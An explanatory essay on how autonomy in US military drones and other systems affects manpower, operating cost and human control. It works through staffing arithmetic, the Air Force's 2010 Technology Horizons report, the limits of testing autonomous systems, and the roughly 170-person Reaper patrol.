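# Autonomy in military air, space and cyber operations: what it does to manpower, cost and human control

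## How autonomy can change the number of people a military operation needs

Military autonomy is the use of machines that choose their own actions towards a goal, within limits people have set. Armed forces use, or hope to use, such machines to fly drones, plan air battles, shoot down missiles, steer satellites and repair computer networks. They expect the machines to save money by taking over part of the work of people, who are expensive. They also expect the machines to keep up with sensor data, which now arrives faster than people can read it. The US Air Force stated both expectations in a 2010 study.

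The expectation about money is harder to check than it looks. A crew on the ground flies the Reaper, an American drone, so an aircraft with no pilot aboard can still need one. Whether a machine reduces the number of jobs depends on who must be on duty while it works and how the military counts jobs.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

An automated machine carries out a fixed task by preset rules. Examples are a washing machine and an autopilot that holds the height and heading the pilot set. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions towards a goal, in conditions that nobody fully foresaw. A robot vacuum cleaner that can steer round a chair left in a new place has a little autonomy. A drone sent to photograph a bridge has more if it plans its own route and changes it when an unexpected radar switches on.

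The border between automation and autonomy isn't sharp, since every autonomous system runs on rules at some level. The difference that matters for manpower is who handles situations nobody planned for. An automated system needs a person available to handle them, while an autonomous one should handle some of them alone.

Systems also differ in when a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. A banking app that holds a payment until the customer confirms it works this way, and so does a drone whose software marks a possible target but cannot fire until an operator agrees. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Adaptive cruise control automatically slows a car for the traffic ahead, but the driver can override it with a pedal. Similarly, a ship's gun can fire on incoming missiles by itself while an officer watches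 and can switch it off.

The complexity of a weapon's software is separate from whether it needs permission to act. The ship's gun may follow simple rules and fire without an operator's approval, while a drone may plan its flight in sophisticated ways and still need permission. American policy uses "autonomous" to describe weapons that don't need this permission. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, is quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, even when an operator is supervising. The ship's gun is therefore an autonomous weapon under this definition, however simple its software.

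Militaries usually move a person from in the loop to on the loop because time is short. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, which the 2023 version replaced, allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too urgent or too numerous for a person to approve each response, but never to select people as targets.

### Why one seat takes five people

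Manpower means posts, not the people who fill them. *Optimizing Total Force Management* (Wolfanger, Belcher and colleagues, 2021) describes manpower management as defining and funding the numbers and types of positions that each unit needs. The U.S. Air Force's manpower instruction, *AFI38-101* (2019), separates funded posts from unfunded ones and recognises three kinds of manpower: military personnel, civilian employees and contracted services.

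A control-room seat that must be occupied day and night needs cover for 8,760 hours a year. Air Force manuals also call the seat a post, but here "seat" means the place and "post" means one full-time job. The number of posts a seat needs depends on how many hours one person can cover, for which the Air Force's official figure is the man-hour availability factor. The RAND study *Air Force Manpower Determinants* (Robbert, Harrington and colleagues, 2020) gives the 2016 peacetime value as 148.79 hours a month, or about 1,785 a year.

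$$\frac{8{,}760}{148.79 \times 12} \approx 4.9$$

A 40-hour week leaves roughly 167 working hours in a month after public holidays. The Air Force subtracts 8.9 of these hours for leave, 4.2 for training and 5.3 for everything else, such as medical visits and moves between bases. The other services subtract more, so by the same arithmetic an Army or Navy seat takes just over five people and a Coast Guard seat takes 5.6.

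Many round-the-clock seats need more than five people. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Work Processes and Procedures* (2024) gives the example of a two-person guard position that is always open. Drawing and returning weapons adds 40 minutes to each of the three daily shifts, so each seat takes 26 hours of work a day. The guards are also unavailable for 18 hours a month because of qualification training and 7.3 hours because of rules on bearing arms. The position therefore needs 12.886 people, or about 6.4 per seat.

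That example matters for autonomy because a person who supervises a machine has to stay good at the job the machine normally does. If a drone supervisor needed the same 18 hours a month in a simulator, the seat would take 5.6 people instead of 4.9, even though the machine had made the shift easier.

Some of these numbers are given to three decimal places but are less precise than that. The Air Force expects most military units to absorb 7.7 per cent of their work as overtime before it adds another post. Robbert and colleagues estimated that its way of applying this rule yields about 4,200 fewer posts than the Army's rounding method would for the same work. The posts a support unit needs are harder to count than seats in a control room, and the Air Force estimates them by fitting a line through data from about ten bases. When Robbert and colleagues simulated this method, the median error was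 19 per cent, so where the line predicts five posts, the real need is probably four or six. If software is said to have cut such a unit's requirement by a tenth, the cut may therefore be smaller than the error in the requirement itself.

U.S. Air Force analysts recognise "standby time", when a worker must be present and ready but has nothing to do. Counting this time probably does more than any other accounting practice to reduce the savings people expect from autonomy. Gate guards, for example, have a lot of standby time. Making their work lighter saves no posts, because the Air Force pays for them to be present. It can save a post only if someone decides that nobody needs to be there.

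### What the purchase price leaves out

A system's lifecycle cost covers development (design and testing), the purchase of each copy, and operating and support. Operating and support cost is the yearly spending on people, fuel, parts, maintenance and software once the system is in service. Historically, it has made up about 70 per cent of the lifecycle cost of weapon systems, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

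Suppose a system costs $100 million over its life, with $10 million for development, $20 million for purchase and $70 million for operation and support. A competing system at half the purchase price saves $10 million, but that saving disappears if it costs 15 per cent more to operate and support. Increases of that size are common. Of 36 weapon systems that the Pentagon reviewed for 2023 and 2024, 14 had what American law then called critical growth in operating and support cost, defined as at least 25 per cent above the latest independent estimate or at least 50 per cent above the original one. Part of that growth came from decisions to keep systems in service for longer, rather than from errors in the original estimates. The 70 per cent share for operation and support is a historical figure, and it may not hold for a cheap drone that spends most of peacetime in storage.

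Pentagon accounts divide operating and support cost into five categories, and the cost of people is spread across them. The first, unit-level personnel, covers operators and mechanics who belong to the unit. The others are unit operations such as fuel and training materials, maintenance by people outside the unit, other outside support, and continuing improvements to hardware and software. If an air force replaces ten operators with a software contract, the first category will fall and the last will rise, so anyone who looks only at the first will report a saving even if the total has not fallen.

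Software can also lower costs. GAO estimates that one update to an Army remote-controlled gun mount would save more than $130 million over about 30 years if units install it. The Army had not finished installing it.

### Fewer people, more work, or different people

In a hypothetical control room, four operators watch 20 satellites around the clock. Keeping each seat filled takes 4.9 people, so the four seats need 19.6, or about 20 people.

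Autonomy can let fewer people do the same work in the room. If software takes over the routine health checks and the commander closes one seat, the room needs 14.7 people, or 15 posts instead of 20. But the number of people falls only when a seat closes. If the software removes a quarter of every operator's work and all four seats stay open, the room still needs 20 people, each with less to do.

Closing a seat that requires five posts may not take five people off the payroll, because some posts may be unfunded. Suppose a room requires 20 posts but has money for only 16. If the requirement drops to 15, the four unfunded posts disappear first and only one salary is saved. Robbert and colleagues found that applying a revised staffing standard typically changes only the number of unfunded posts at a base. When funded posts do come free, U.S. Air Force rules let the wing, the main unit at a base,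 keep and redistribute them unless a higher headquarters has ruled otherwise.

Or the commander can keep all 20 people, who might watch 40 satellites with the same software. Manpower per satellite would fall from one post to half a post, but the force would still have 20 people to pay. Most disputes about whether autonomy saves people can't be settled until it's clear whether they are about manpower per task or total manpower. If the force was going to buy the extra satellites anyway, it has avoided hiring 20 more people, and that is a real saving. If it bought them because the software made them easy to run, the saving is much harder to defend.

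Finally, the work can move to different people. If the commander closes two seats, that frees about ten people, but the room now needs four people to maintain and reprogram the software, three to check each update before it goes live and three to analyse the extra data. The total is 20 again. Most of the new work can be done in office hours, so each new job takes one person, whereas a round-the-clock seat takes 4.9. Closing one seat therefore makes room for about five specialists, ignoring any difference in salary. If those specialists are contractors, the number of people in uniform falls by half even though the total is unchanged.

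Autonomy has a smaller effect on staffing outside the room. Every base has cooks, clerks, guards and builders, and the Department of the Air Force's *Manpower Programming* (2025) uses a "base support tail" factor to estimate how many of these posts to add or cut when the number of mission posts changes. The factor leaves out the fixed number of posts needed to run a base at all. It also counts buildings, vehicles and aircraft as sources of support work, so a force that replaces people with more machines may need fewer posts to support its people but more to support its machines.

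### Four things "control" can mean

An officer who says that humans remain in control of the drone that has to photograph a bridge could mean any of four things. A person may set the goal, such as photographing the bridge before noon. A person may choose the action by picking the route, the height and the moment to turn. A person may approve an action that the software has chosen. Or a person may only be able to stop the drone once it has begun.

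Setting a drone's goal takes a person minutes per mission. If a person must instead choose every action, the work takes their full attention for the whole flight, so each drone needs at least one operator.

Approval falls in between, and the number of operators it requires depends on how often each drone needs a decision and how long the decision takes. If each drone needs six decisions an hour and each decision takes two minutes, one drone takes up 12 minutes of an operator's hour and five take up all of it. Five is then the upper limit on fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle at once, and the practical limit is lower because requests bunch together. If each decision takes 30 seconds instead, the limit rises to 20 drones and the operator posts needed per drone fall by three quarters. The whole saving comes from giving the operator less time to examine each request, which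 increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should have raised doubt.

A person who only has to be ready to stop a machine does very little but still occupies a full post. This is standby time, because somebody must be present, awake and informed in case they need to intervene, and keeping that post filled takes 4.9 people. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore saves no posts unless that person also watches more machines, which makes it more likely that two will go wrong at the same time. The Pentagon's directive also includes human error and faulty interaction between human and machine in its list of possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

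A person on the ground needs a working radio link to steer a drone, approve its actions or stop it, and that link can fail. In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it must not attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. After the link fails, people control the drone only through decisions they made before it took off or while they could still reach it.

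## The US Air Force's 2010 case for autonomy

In June 2009 the US Air Force's civilian head, Michael Donley, and its top general, Norton Schwartz, asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, which research the service should fund over the next decade. Dahm answered in May 2010 with the *Report on Technology Horizons*. His main conclusion was that the service should use autonomous systems in nearly everything it did, because they could increase its capabilities and reduce the number of people it needed.

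Dahm wrote as an adviser, and his conclusions weren't official policy. But in the foreword to the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2011), a reprint of the report, Donley and Schwartz said they were focusing a meaningful part of the Air Force's research laboratory on the technologies he had chosen.

Dahm described what engineers could credibly achieve and said he was not predicting the future. He allowed about ten years for a technology to mature and another ten for the Air Force to turn it into working equipment. On that timetable, most of the savings would arrive in the 2020s, so some should be visible by now.

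### The argument from the payroll

Dahm expected little or no real growth in defence budgets, because the federal government would owe an ageing population more and more in pensions and medical benefits. Pay and benefits were also taking a growing share of the Air Force's own budget. Of three running costs that technology could reduce (people, energy and upkeep), he judged people to be by far the largest. Yet researchers had paid much less attention to reducing the need for people. He wanted the Air Force's research to aim at lower running costs as much as at new weapons.

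One of Dahm's examples was a drone's camera, which can send all its footage to the ground for people to examine. He proposed putting a computer beside the camera to compare new images with old ones and send the raw pictures only when something had changed. The drone would then need less radio capacity and fewer analysts.

He treated doing the same work with fewer people as equivalent to getting more work from the same people. His argument started with the payroll, but only using fewer people makes the payroll smaller.

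Another of Dahm's proposals shows how extra capability can increase the need for people. He suggested that functions one large aircraft might combine, such as a camera, a radar, a jammer and a weapon, be spread over several small aircraft, with spares. For example, a force might fly two drones for each of these four functions, with each shot having an even chance of destroying its target. By Dahm's formula, an enemy who spreads shots evenly would need about six for an even chance of ending the mission, compared with one against the single aircraft. But if each drone needs its own operator's seat, flying all eight around the clock takes about 39 people, compared with five for one seat. To gain the extra protection without the extra crews, the force needs autonomy that lets one operator at a time run all eight drones.

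Dahm counted speed as an advantage in itself, separate from any savings on salaries. A force whose software plans and decides can act sooner than an enemy whose staff do that work. He also expected people to keep control of strike decisions for the foreseeable future, which limits the gain. Suppose analysts take ten minutes to find a target in a set of images and an officer takes two minutes to approve an attack. Software that finds the target in one second makes the search 600 times as fast but the whole process only about six times as fast, because the officer still needs two minutes. Any further gain has to come from a shorter review or from letting the software act unless somebody stops it.

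Dahm wrote that greater use of autonomy offered potentially enormous increases in capability, and that "if implemented correctly" it could bring them in ways that also saved manpower and money. The condition applies only to the savings, so an air force could buy a more capable drone and end up with a larger payroll without contradicting him. This makes the promised savings hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a programme that did not reduce manpower was badly run.

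### People as the weakest component

In his second main finding, Dahm expected that by 2030 the people who remained would be the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes, because their speed would not improve as machines' did. In 2010, people were still better than machines at many tasks, but sensors already produced so much data that the staff needed to process it had become an enormous burden.

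Dahm proposed more autonomy, so that less data reached people, and better displays and controls for the data that did. He also proposed changing the people themselves, and discussed drugs and implants to improve memory, alertness, thinking, sight and hearing, as well as direct links between brainwaves and machines. The Air Force might also screen recruits for particular jobs by their brainwaves or genes. He accepted that some of these methods might seem distasteful, but warned that adversaries might use them anyway, including genetic modification.

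It is hard to check whether people have become the weakest component, because a person can be the weakest part of a system in one respect and the strongest in another. An analyst who needs ten seconds per image is the slowest part of a system that collects 100 images a second. But the analyst may also be the only part that can recognise a line of vehicles as a wedding party, so removing the analyst would make the system faster but more dangerous.

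Augmentation also saves fewer posts than it may seem to, because a drug or implant saves a post only if it lets one person do work that used to take two. An operator who takes a drug to stay alert still fills only one post.

### Why nobody can test every case

According to Dahm, engineers in 2010 could already build systems with far more autonomy than the Air Force was using, but they had no accepted way to show that such systems would behave properly. Showing this requires verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Dahm called the lack of suitable methods for these checks the greatest technical barrier to autonomy in the near to medium term.

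His reason was the number of situations a system can face. Imagine a drone whose software receives 50 yes-or-no signals, such as whether the radio link works, whether fuel is low and whether a radar is tracking it. Each signal doubles the number of possible combinations:

$$2^{50} = 1{,}125{,}899{,}906{,}842{,}624 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$$

A simulator that ran a million tests a second would need almost 36 years to try every combination of the drone's 50 signals. A billion tests would cover less than a millionth of those combinations. With ten more signals, the simulator would need more than 36,000 years. If the drone's response also depended on the two previous readings of its 50 signals, there would be $2^{150}$ cases, or about $1.4 \times 10^{45}$.

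Engineers can trust a system even when it has too many possible inputs to test. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, vastly more than the drone with 50 signals, but engineers can prove that it works because arithmetic defines the right answer to every sum. Nobody can write down the right response to every combination of weather, damage and enemy action, so a drone's testers lack a definition of correct behaviour as well as the time to try every case.

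Random testing can help estimate how often a system fails, even when there are too many possible cases to test them all. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, the chance that it passes 3,000 random tests is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 per cent. Testers who see 3,000 passes in a row can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. This works only if the tests resemble the conditions the system will face. In war, the enemy chooses many of those conditions and will recreate any combination it finds that makes the drone fail.

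Until testing shows that a drone can cope alone, the Air Force has to keep somebody ready to take over, so it can't cut the operator's position. Dahm thought it might take a decade or more to develop the test methods. He still set 2017 as the target for demonstrating highly autonomous decision-making software whose results researchers could compare with those of human operators.

### Whether an enemy gains by skipping the tests

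Dahm also saw a strategic danger in the testing problem. Highly autonomous systems are easier to build than to certify, so a country that doesn't insist on certification could field more autonomy sooner. He thought the United States could counter this advantage only by developing better methods of verification and validation.

The argument works best for cheap weapons that a country uses far from its own forces. Skipping tests saves time but leaves errors in the software when a war starts. If the country launches 100 poorly tested drones at an airfield and 30 fall into the sea, it loses only those 30 drones. But if equally unreliable software controls the missiles that defend its own airfields, they may shoot down its own pilots.

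The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, found that no unmanned, autonomous US system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), describes how the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led the military to put prototypes into service. The benefits were large. Drones watched convoy routes for people planting bombs, and armed drones could attack a target they had been following without waiting for another aircraft.

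Those benefits came with drawbacks, including a need for more staff. Troops often learned to use the systems in combat and used them in ways the designers hadn't foreseen. The Defense Science Board found that when a system couldn't cope, the forces usually added staff to work around its limits. This experience supports Dahm's claim that skipping certification brings capability sooner, but it also suggests that a country that skips it will need more people. The evidence is indirect, because most of these machines were remotely controlled and flew where the enemy could barely threaten them.

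### From replacing people to working with them

By 2012 the Air Force had declared that its most critical staffing shortage was in unmanned aircraft. The Defense Science Board still saw large potential savings. One operator could manage several aircraft if software handled take-off, landing and navigation between set points. Aircraft that monitored the condition of their own equipment would need fewer maintenance staff.

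About a third of the staff who supported Air Force drones processed the data the drones collected, and they were struggling to keep up. The Defense Science Board proposed software that would let each analyst process more data. When analysts are already behind, such software is likely to reduce the backlog before it reduces the number of analysts.

Some of the software already existed. The Defense Science Board reported that the services were making too little use of proven technology for automatic take-off and landing, route planning, and return to base after losing contact. Poor design and coordination limited its use, and the services could start saving work without a breakthrough in testing.

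Members of the Defense Science Board warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. If software lands a drone, for instance, people take on new tasks, such as giving it the right runway, noticing when the runway closes and staying in practice at landing by hand. The board concluded that the true value of unmanned systems was in extending what people could do, not in replacing them directly. In a briefing on the study, however, board members said they expected the main benefits in space to be fewer staff on the ground and more flexible missions.

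Three years later, Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's chief scientist, took a similar position in *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). She wrote that the service should combine people and autonomous systems in teams instead of trying to design people out. She still listed lower staffing costs among the promised benefits of autonomy, but she reported from decades of experience with aircraft that automation introduced to reduce workload had often failed to do so.

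One reason is that automation tends to help people most when they are least busy. Endsley noted that in aircraft it has often reduced work during the quiet part of a flight and added to it during take-off and landing. This affects manpower because a force needs enough operators for its busiest moments. Suppose an operator is busy 50 per cent of the time while a drone cruises and 90 per cent while it lands. If new software changes those figures to 20 and 95 per cent, the operator's average workload falls, but the operator still can't land two drones at once. The force can then use fewer operators only if it arranges for the drones to land at different times.

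People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Their attention can decline after as little as 30 minutes, and Endsley described how people overseeing automation notice a fault late and then need time to understand it. A person on the loop may therefore add to staffing costs but be of little help when something goes wrong.

Software that recommends decisions can slow them down, because the operator has to weigh the recommendation along with everything else, and a bad recommendation makes a mistake more likely. Endsley found better results when people made their own decision first and software then looked for flaws in it. This reduces automation bias and improves decisions, but it doesn't reduce the number of posts, because the person still does all the original work.

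Endsley accepted full autonomy where people are too slow to react. Her example was a system on the F-16 fighter that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control at the last possible moment, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot. The system can save the pilot's life, but the aircraft still needs a pilot. For most work, she wanted control to pass back and forth between person and machine as circumstances changed.

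Dahm had also wanted adjustable autonomy and closer links between people and machines, so the two reports differ more in emphasis than in content. He worried that people would be too slow for the machines, while Endsley valued people because they could handle situations the designers had missed. She expected nearly all Air Force operations to need both people and machines for the foreseeable future. If she was right, the Air Force will keep much of the payroll that worried Dahm.

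The Pentagon's research managers still aimed to use fewer people. In March 2015, three months before Endsley's report, the DoD Autonomy Community of Interest (2015), which coordinated autonomy research across the armed services, listed manpower efficiencies first among the reasons for that research.

Later studies gave more prominence to other benefits. In *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, Llorens summarised the military value that members of the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) saw in autonomy: fewer people in danger, faster and better decisions, and missions that would otherwise be impossible. Keeping people out of danger is a different goal from employing fewer of them, since a pilot who moves from a cockpit to a control room is much safer but costs about as much.

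Greg Zacharias, Endsley's successor, wrote the second volume of her series, which the Air Force released three years late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, 2019) offered senior officers a vision of what autonomous systems could do and researchers a general framework for building them. Air University Press's announcement of the book listed the main benefits as protection for airmen, greater effectiveness and new ways of operating, but did not include the payroll savings with which Dahm had begun his argument.

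### Systems that learn

Software that learns from examples is harder to test. Its designers show it many cases and let it adjust itself until its answers are good enough, so they don't have to foresee every situation and write a rule for it. But Endsley warned that even the developers often don't fully understand how the resulting software will behave, and that existing methods of verification and validation were generally insufficient for it.

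She also described a difficult trade-off. Drones that keep learning in service may come to behave differently even if they left the factory identical, so a crew that knows one can't predict another. Engineers can keep the drones identical by stopping the learning before delivery, but the drones may then fail when conditions change. The Naval Research Advisory Committee, which advised the US Navy on science, reached a similar view of testing. Its members called the most advanced learning software effectively a "black box" and found that many established methods for approving complex systems, such as aircraft software, don't apply to autonomous ones. They also thought success in battle might depend on upgrading the software quickly, which leaves less time to test each new version.

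An alternative to proving that a system will always work is to detect when it faces conditions it cannot handle. The 2016 Defense Science Board study recommended that people or other machines be able to tell whether a system is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*. A drone trained over desert might, for example, hand control to an operator when its camera shows snow. This makes testing easier because engineers can test a simple monitor more thoroughly than the software it checks. It saves less manpower, because an operator has to be available to take over. The Federation also noted that the board had not examined catastrophic failures in depth.

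These problems still shape military testing. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests if a weapon's operating state changes, for instance because it has learned. That rule makes continuous learning in combat impractical, so engineers have a strong reason to freeze the software and retrain it between missions. Researchers can prove some facts about small learned systems, for example that a collision-avoidance system will never advise a turn towards a nearby aircraft in a given position. Such proofs quickly get harder as the systems grow.

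In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's central office for operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office oversees tests that the armed services mostly run themselves, so the order reduced independent scrutiny but didn't halve the amount of testing. The Air Force began flying its drone wingmen that same year.

### The size of the Air Force since 2010

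If autonomy had greatly reduced the Air Force's need for people, the service might have shrunk. Congress authorises an end strength for each service, which is the number of people in uniform on the last day of the fiscal year. For fiscal 2010 it authorised 331,700 people on active duty in the Air Force. For fiscal 2026 it authorised 321,500 in the Air Force and 10,400 in the Space Force, which separated from the Air Force in 2019. The combined total of 331,900 is 200 more than in 2010.

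The number of people on active duty has stayed roughly flat, but autonomy may still have reduced how many the Air Force needed. The service took on more drone and cyber work after 2010, and without autonomy it might have needed, say, 350,000 people by now. Nobody knows the real figure, so the saving can't be calculated. The two totals also don't cover exactly the same work, because the Space Force took in people from the Army and Navy.

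Budget politics can change end strength more than software plausibly could. Congress authorised 312,980 people for fiscal 2015, when legal caps limited defence spending. That was almost 19,000 fewer than five years earlier, and the number later rose. End strength also leaves out civilians, contractors and part-time reservists, so it falls whenever contractors take over work from people in uniform.

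Spending on personnel is an even less reliable guide, because it depends on pay as well as on how many people are employed. If the cost of each person rose by 1 per cent a year more than inflation, an air force of constant size would pay 17 per cent more in real terms after 16 years. The payroll could therefore grow even if autonomy saved thousands of posts. A fairer test is to compare the posts needed for one task before and after the software was introduced.

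## The Reaper drone: no pilot aboard, but about 170 people per patrol

The Reaper is an American propeller-driven drone that carries cameras to watch the ground and can fire missiles at targets there. The US Air Force flew it alongside an older, smaller drone, the Predator, until the Predator retired in 2018. A pilot on the ground flies each aircraft, so neither has much autonomy. People still have to do the pilot's work, and taking the pilot out of the aircraft created more work.

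The Air Force counts drone operations in combat air patrols. A patrol keeps one drone over an area day and night, which takes several aircraft and crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts a Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people. A patrol by the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone that flies higher, takes about 260. At 170 people each, 60 Reaper patrols need 10,200 people.

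### Who the 170 people are

Mechanics at an airfield near the operation fuel, arm and repair the drones. A launch crew at the same airfield handles takeoff, then passes control over an electronic link to a mission crew in the United States. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) says each crew has a pilot, usually an officer, and an enlisted sensor operator who controls the cameras. Mission crews relieve one another during flights that often last more than 20 hours, and the launch crew takes back control to land. The launch crew works beside the runway because commands sent by satellite arrive late, which does little harm at high altitude but can cause a crash on landing.

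This arrangement requires fewer people because the mission crews live at home and work in shifts. If they went abroad, the Air Force would need other crews at home to replace them at the end of each tour.

The drone's video goes to analysts at separate intelligence centres. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2016), these centres processed 381,000 hours of video in fiscal 2015, about as much as 43 cameras recording nonstop for a year. Analysts at the centre in Langley, Virginia, worked up to 14 hours a day for six days in a row, and one said that after a few such days people thought less critically about the images. In October 2015 their commanders limited them to ten hours a day for four days in a row. The analysts were fresher afterwards, but shorter shifts mean that more analysts are needed to staff each seat.

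Other staff maintain the control stations and satellite links. The magazine did not divide the 170 people by job, but other figures allow a rough estimate. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Pentagon, gives ten pilots and ten sensor operators for each Predator or Reaper patrol. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that about a third of the staff who supported Air Force drones processed data, which would be about 57 of the 170.

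| People per patrol | Predator or Reaper | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 15 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 15 |
| Analysts | about 57 (estimate) | about 160 |
| Mechanics, launch crews, communications and other staff | about 93 (estimate) | about 70 (estimate) |
| Total | about 170 | about 260 |

The figures come from different years, so the estimates could easily be wrong by ten or more people. They still show that the Global Hawk's extra people are analysts. Excluding analysts, a Global Hawk patrol takes about 100 people and a Reaper patrol about 113. The Global Hawk needs a bigger staff because it collects more pictures, not because it is harder to fly.

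### Why one pilot's seat takes ten pilots

Filling one seat around the clock normally takes 4.9 people, but the Air Force plans for ten pilots per patrol. If ten pilots share the 8,760 hours in a year, each flies 876 hours. That is consistent with what Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force's civilian head, said in 2015, when drone pilots were flying 850 to 900 hours a year on average, four times as much as pilots of crewed aircraft.

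An airman has about 1,785 working hours a year, and a drone pilot spends roughly half of them flying. Norton lists days off, administrative duties and military education among the reasons for the high ratio. Crews also have to train for tasks that don't come up on a quiet patrol, such as attacking targets close to friendly troops.

Drone pilots cost much less to train than fighter pilots. Norton puts the basic course at $70,446 for a drone pilot and almost $1.5 million for a fighter pilot. Leaving the pilot on the ground therefore saves money on each pilot's training, but it doesn't reduce the number of pilots.

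The Air Force could also save money by replacing some uniformed personnel with civilians, without changing the number of positions. Norton estimated that having civilians do part of the launch and landing work would save about $26 million over the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, and that having civilians in the United States fly the drones to and from their patrol areas would save another $68 million.

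### Whether an F-16 needs fewer people

Air Force officers sometimes say that a drone takes more people than a fighter. Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, then head of Air Force training, said that crewed aviation needs roughly 1.5 people per aircraft, while operating one drone takes about ten (Pawlyk, 2018, *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*). He gave an F-16 squadron as an example of a unit that needs much less support.

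Kwast's figures measure different things. His figure of 1.5 people per F-16 can only count pilots, because a squadron also employs mechanics. His figure of ten people per drone matches the number of pilots per patrol, but a patrol uses several drones, so ten is too high even as a count of pilots per drone.

The larger problem is that the comparison ignores time in the air. If a drone pilot flies 876 hours a year and other pilots fly a quarter of that, each of the others flies about 219 hours. Keeping one F-16 in the air all year would then take 40 pilots:

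$$\frac{8{,}760}{219} = 40$$

The Reaper does it with ten pilots and ten sensor operators. At 1.5 pilots per aircraft, those 40 F-16 pilots would fly a force of about 27 fighters, which would also need tanker aircraft for refueling. The figure of 40 is a rough estimate, because James's comparison covered crewed aircraft in general and pilots fly more in wartime.

Norton makes a similar point about larger aircraft, such as the AC-130H gunship, which has a crew of 14. If each crew position needed ten people, as the Reaper pilot's does, a continuous gunship patrol would need 140 aircrew.

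Some of the 170 people would be needed even with a pilot aboard. A crewed aircraft that sent back the same video would need the same analysts. Counting analysts makes the drone look worse than a fighter only because fighters usually carry out short attacks and bring back much less to examine.

Kwast's complaint is stronger when a commander doesn't need continuous coverage. For a single attack on a known building, an F-16 can take off, drop a bomb and return within a few hours. The complaint is also stronger at small, remote airfields. Niles, in *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander*, reported on a search for an armed aircraft that could support special forces from such places. The Reaper can fly for 32 hours, but it needs a ground crew for take-off and landing, and another crew to run a mobile air conditioner that cools its electronics. It also needs a longer runway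 than the crewed alternatives. James Slife, the commander of Air Force special operations, doubted that it suited the job. His concern was the number of people at the airfield, whom he would have to feed and protect even though the pilots were in Nevada.

### Crews for 55 patrols, orders for 60

Demand for drone video grew faster than the Air Force could train crews. In about 2005 the Air Force flew five patrols, which met 56 per cent of the American Middle East command's requirement for video. Ten years later it flew 61 and met about 25 per cent, its intelligence chief, Robert Otto, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. If both percentages refer to patrols, the requirement rose from about nine patrols to more than 240. Commanders had learned what they could do with the video, and they could ask for more without giving anything up.

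*The RPA Problem* (Hebert, 2015) reported that the Air Force was required to fly 60 patrols but had enough people for 55. Crews had worked 12-hour days for years, with two days off after every six days of work. Nine times in eight years, the Air Force flew ten more patrols than it had people for, and crews then had one day off after seven days of work.

The pilot shortage made itself worse because experienced pilots were too busy flying patrols to teach. As a result, the training unit had only 60 per cent of its staff and produced 180 new pilots a year, while the force lost 240. That is a net loss of 60 pilots a year, enough for six patrols at ten pilots each.

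The Pentagon first responded by lowering the Air Force's target from 65 patrols to 60 in 2015. The Army was to fly another 16 with its own drones, and contractors were to fly ten with government-owned drones. In December 2015 the Air Force's combat command asked for $3 billion over five years to double the number of pilots and sensor operators and buy 75 more Reapers, with none of the money going to replace crews with software.

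Three months later the head of that command, General Herbert Carlisle, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee more detail (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on Army Unmanned Aircraft Vehicle and Air Force*, 2016). He said the ratio had once fallen to seven crews per patrol, which he called far too low. At that ratio, each pilot would have to fly 1,251 hours a year. Carlisle said 60 patrols needed about 1,000 pilots and the force had 83 per cent of them.

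Sixty patrols with ten pilots each need 600 pilots, about 400 fewer than Carlisle's total of 1,000. The other 400 presumably launch and land aircraft, teach, or work in headquarters. That total would be enough only if every crew flew combat missions all the time. Carlisle wanted at least 300 more pilots so that a quarter to a third of the force could train or rest, and he agreed with a senator's estimate of about 1,400 in all. That is about 23 pilots per patrol, more than twice the official ratio of ten.

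The Air Force gained pilots, but GAO found in 2020 that the shortage had hardly eased. In August 2015 the force had 908 active-duty pilots for 1,168 funded posts, a shortfall of 22 per cent. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots, an increase of 45 per cent, but funded posts had risen to 1,652 and the shortfall was still 20 per cent. The shortfall of sensor operators grew from less than 10 per cent in fiscal 2016 to 28 per cent in 2019, and officials worried that private companies were hiring these operators away.

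The Air Force also didn't know how many instructors it needed. It still based the number on a 2009 course that had 49 days of training, although the course now took 83 days. The extra days alone would raise the teaching load for each class by about 70 per cent. The promised breaks from combat were not due in full until fiscal 2024.

If software had halved each crew's work during those years, the Air Force would almost certainly have flown more patrols or rested its crews instead of cutting posts.

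### What a drone costs per hour

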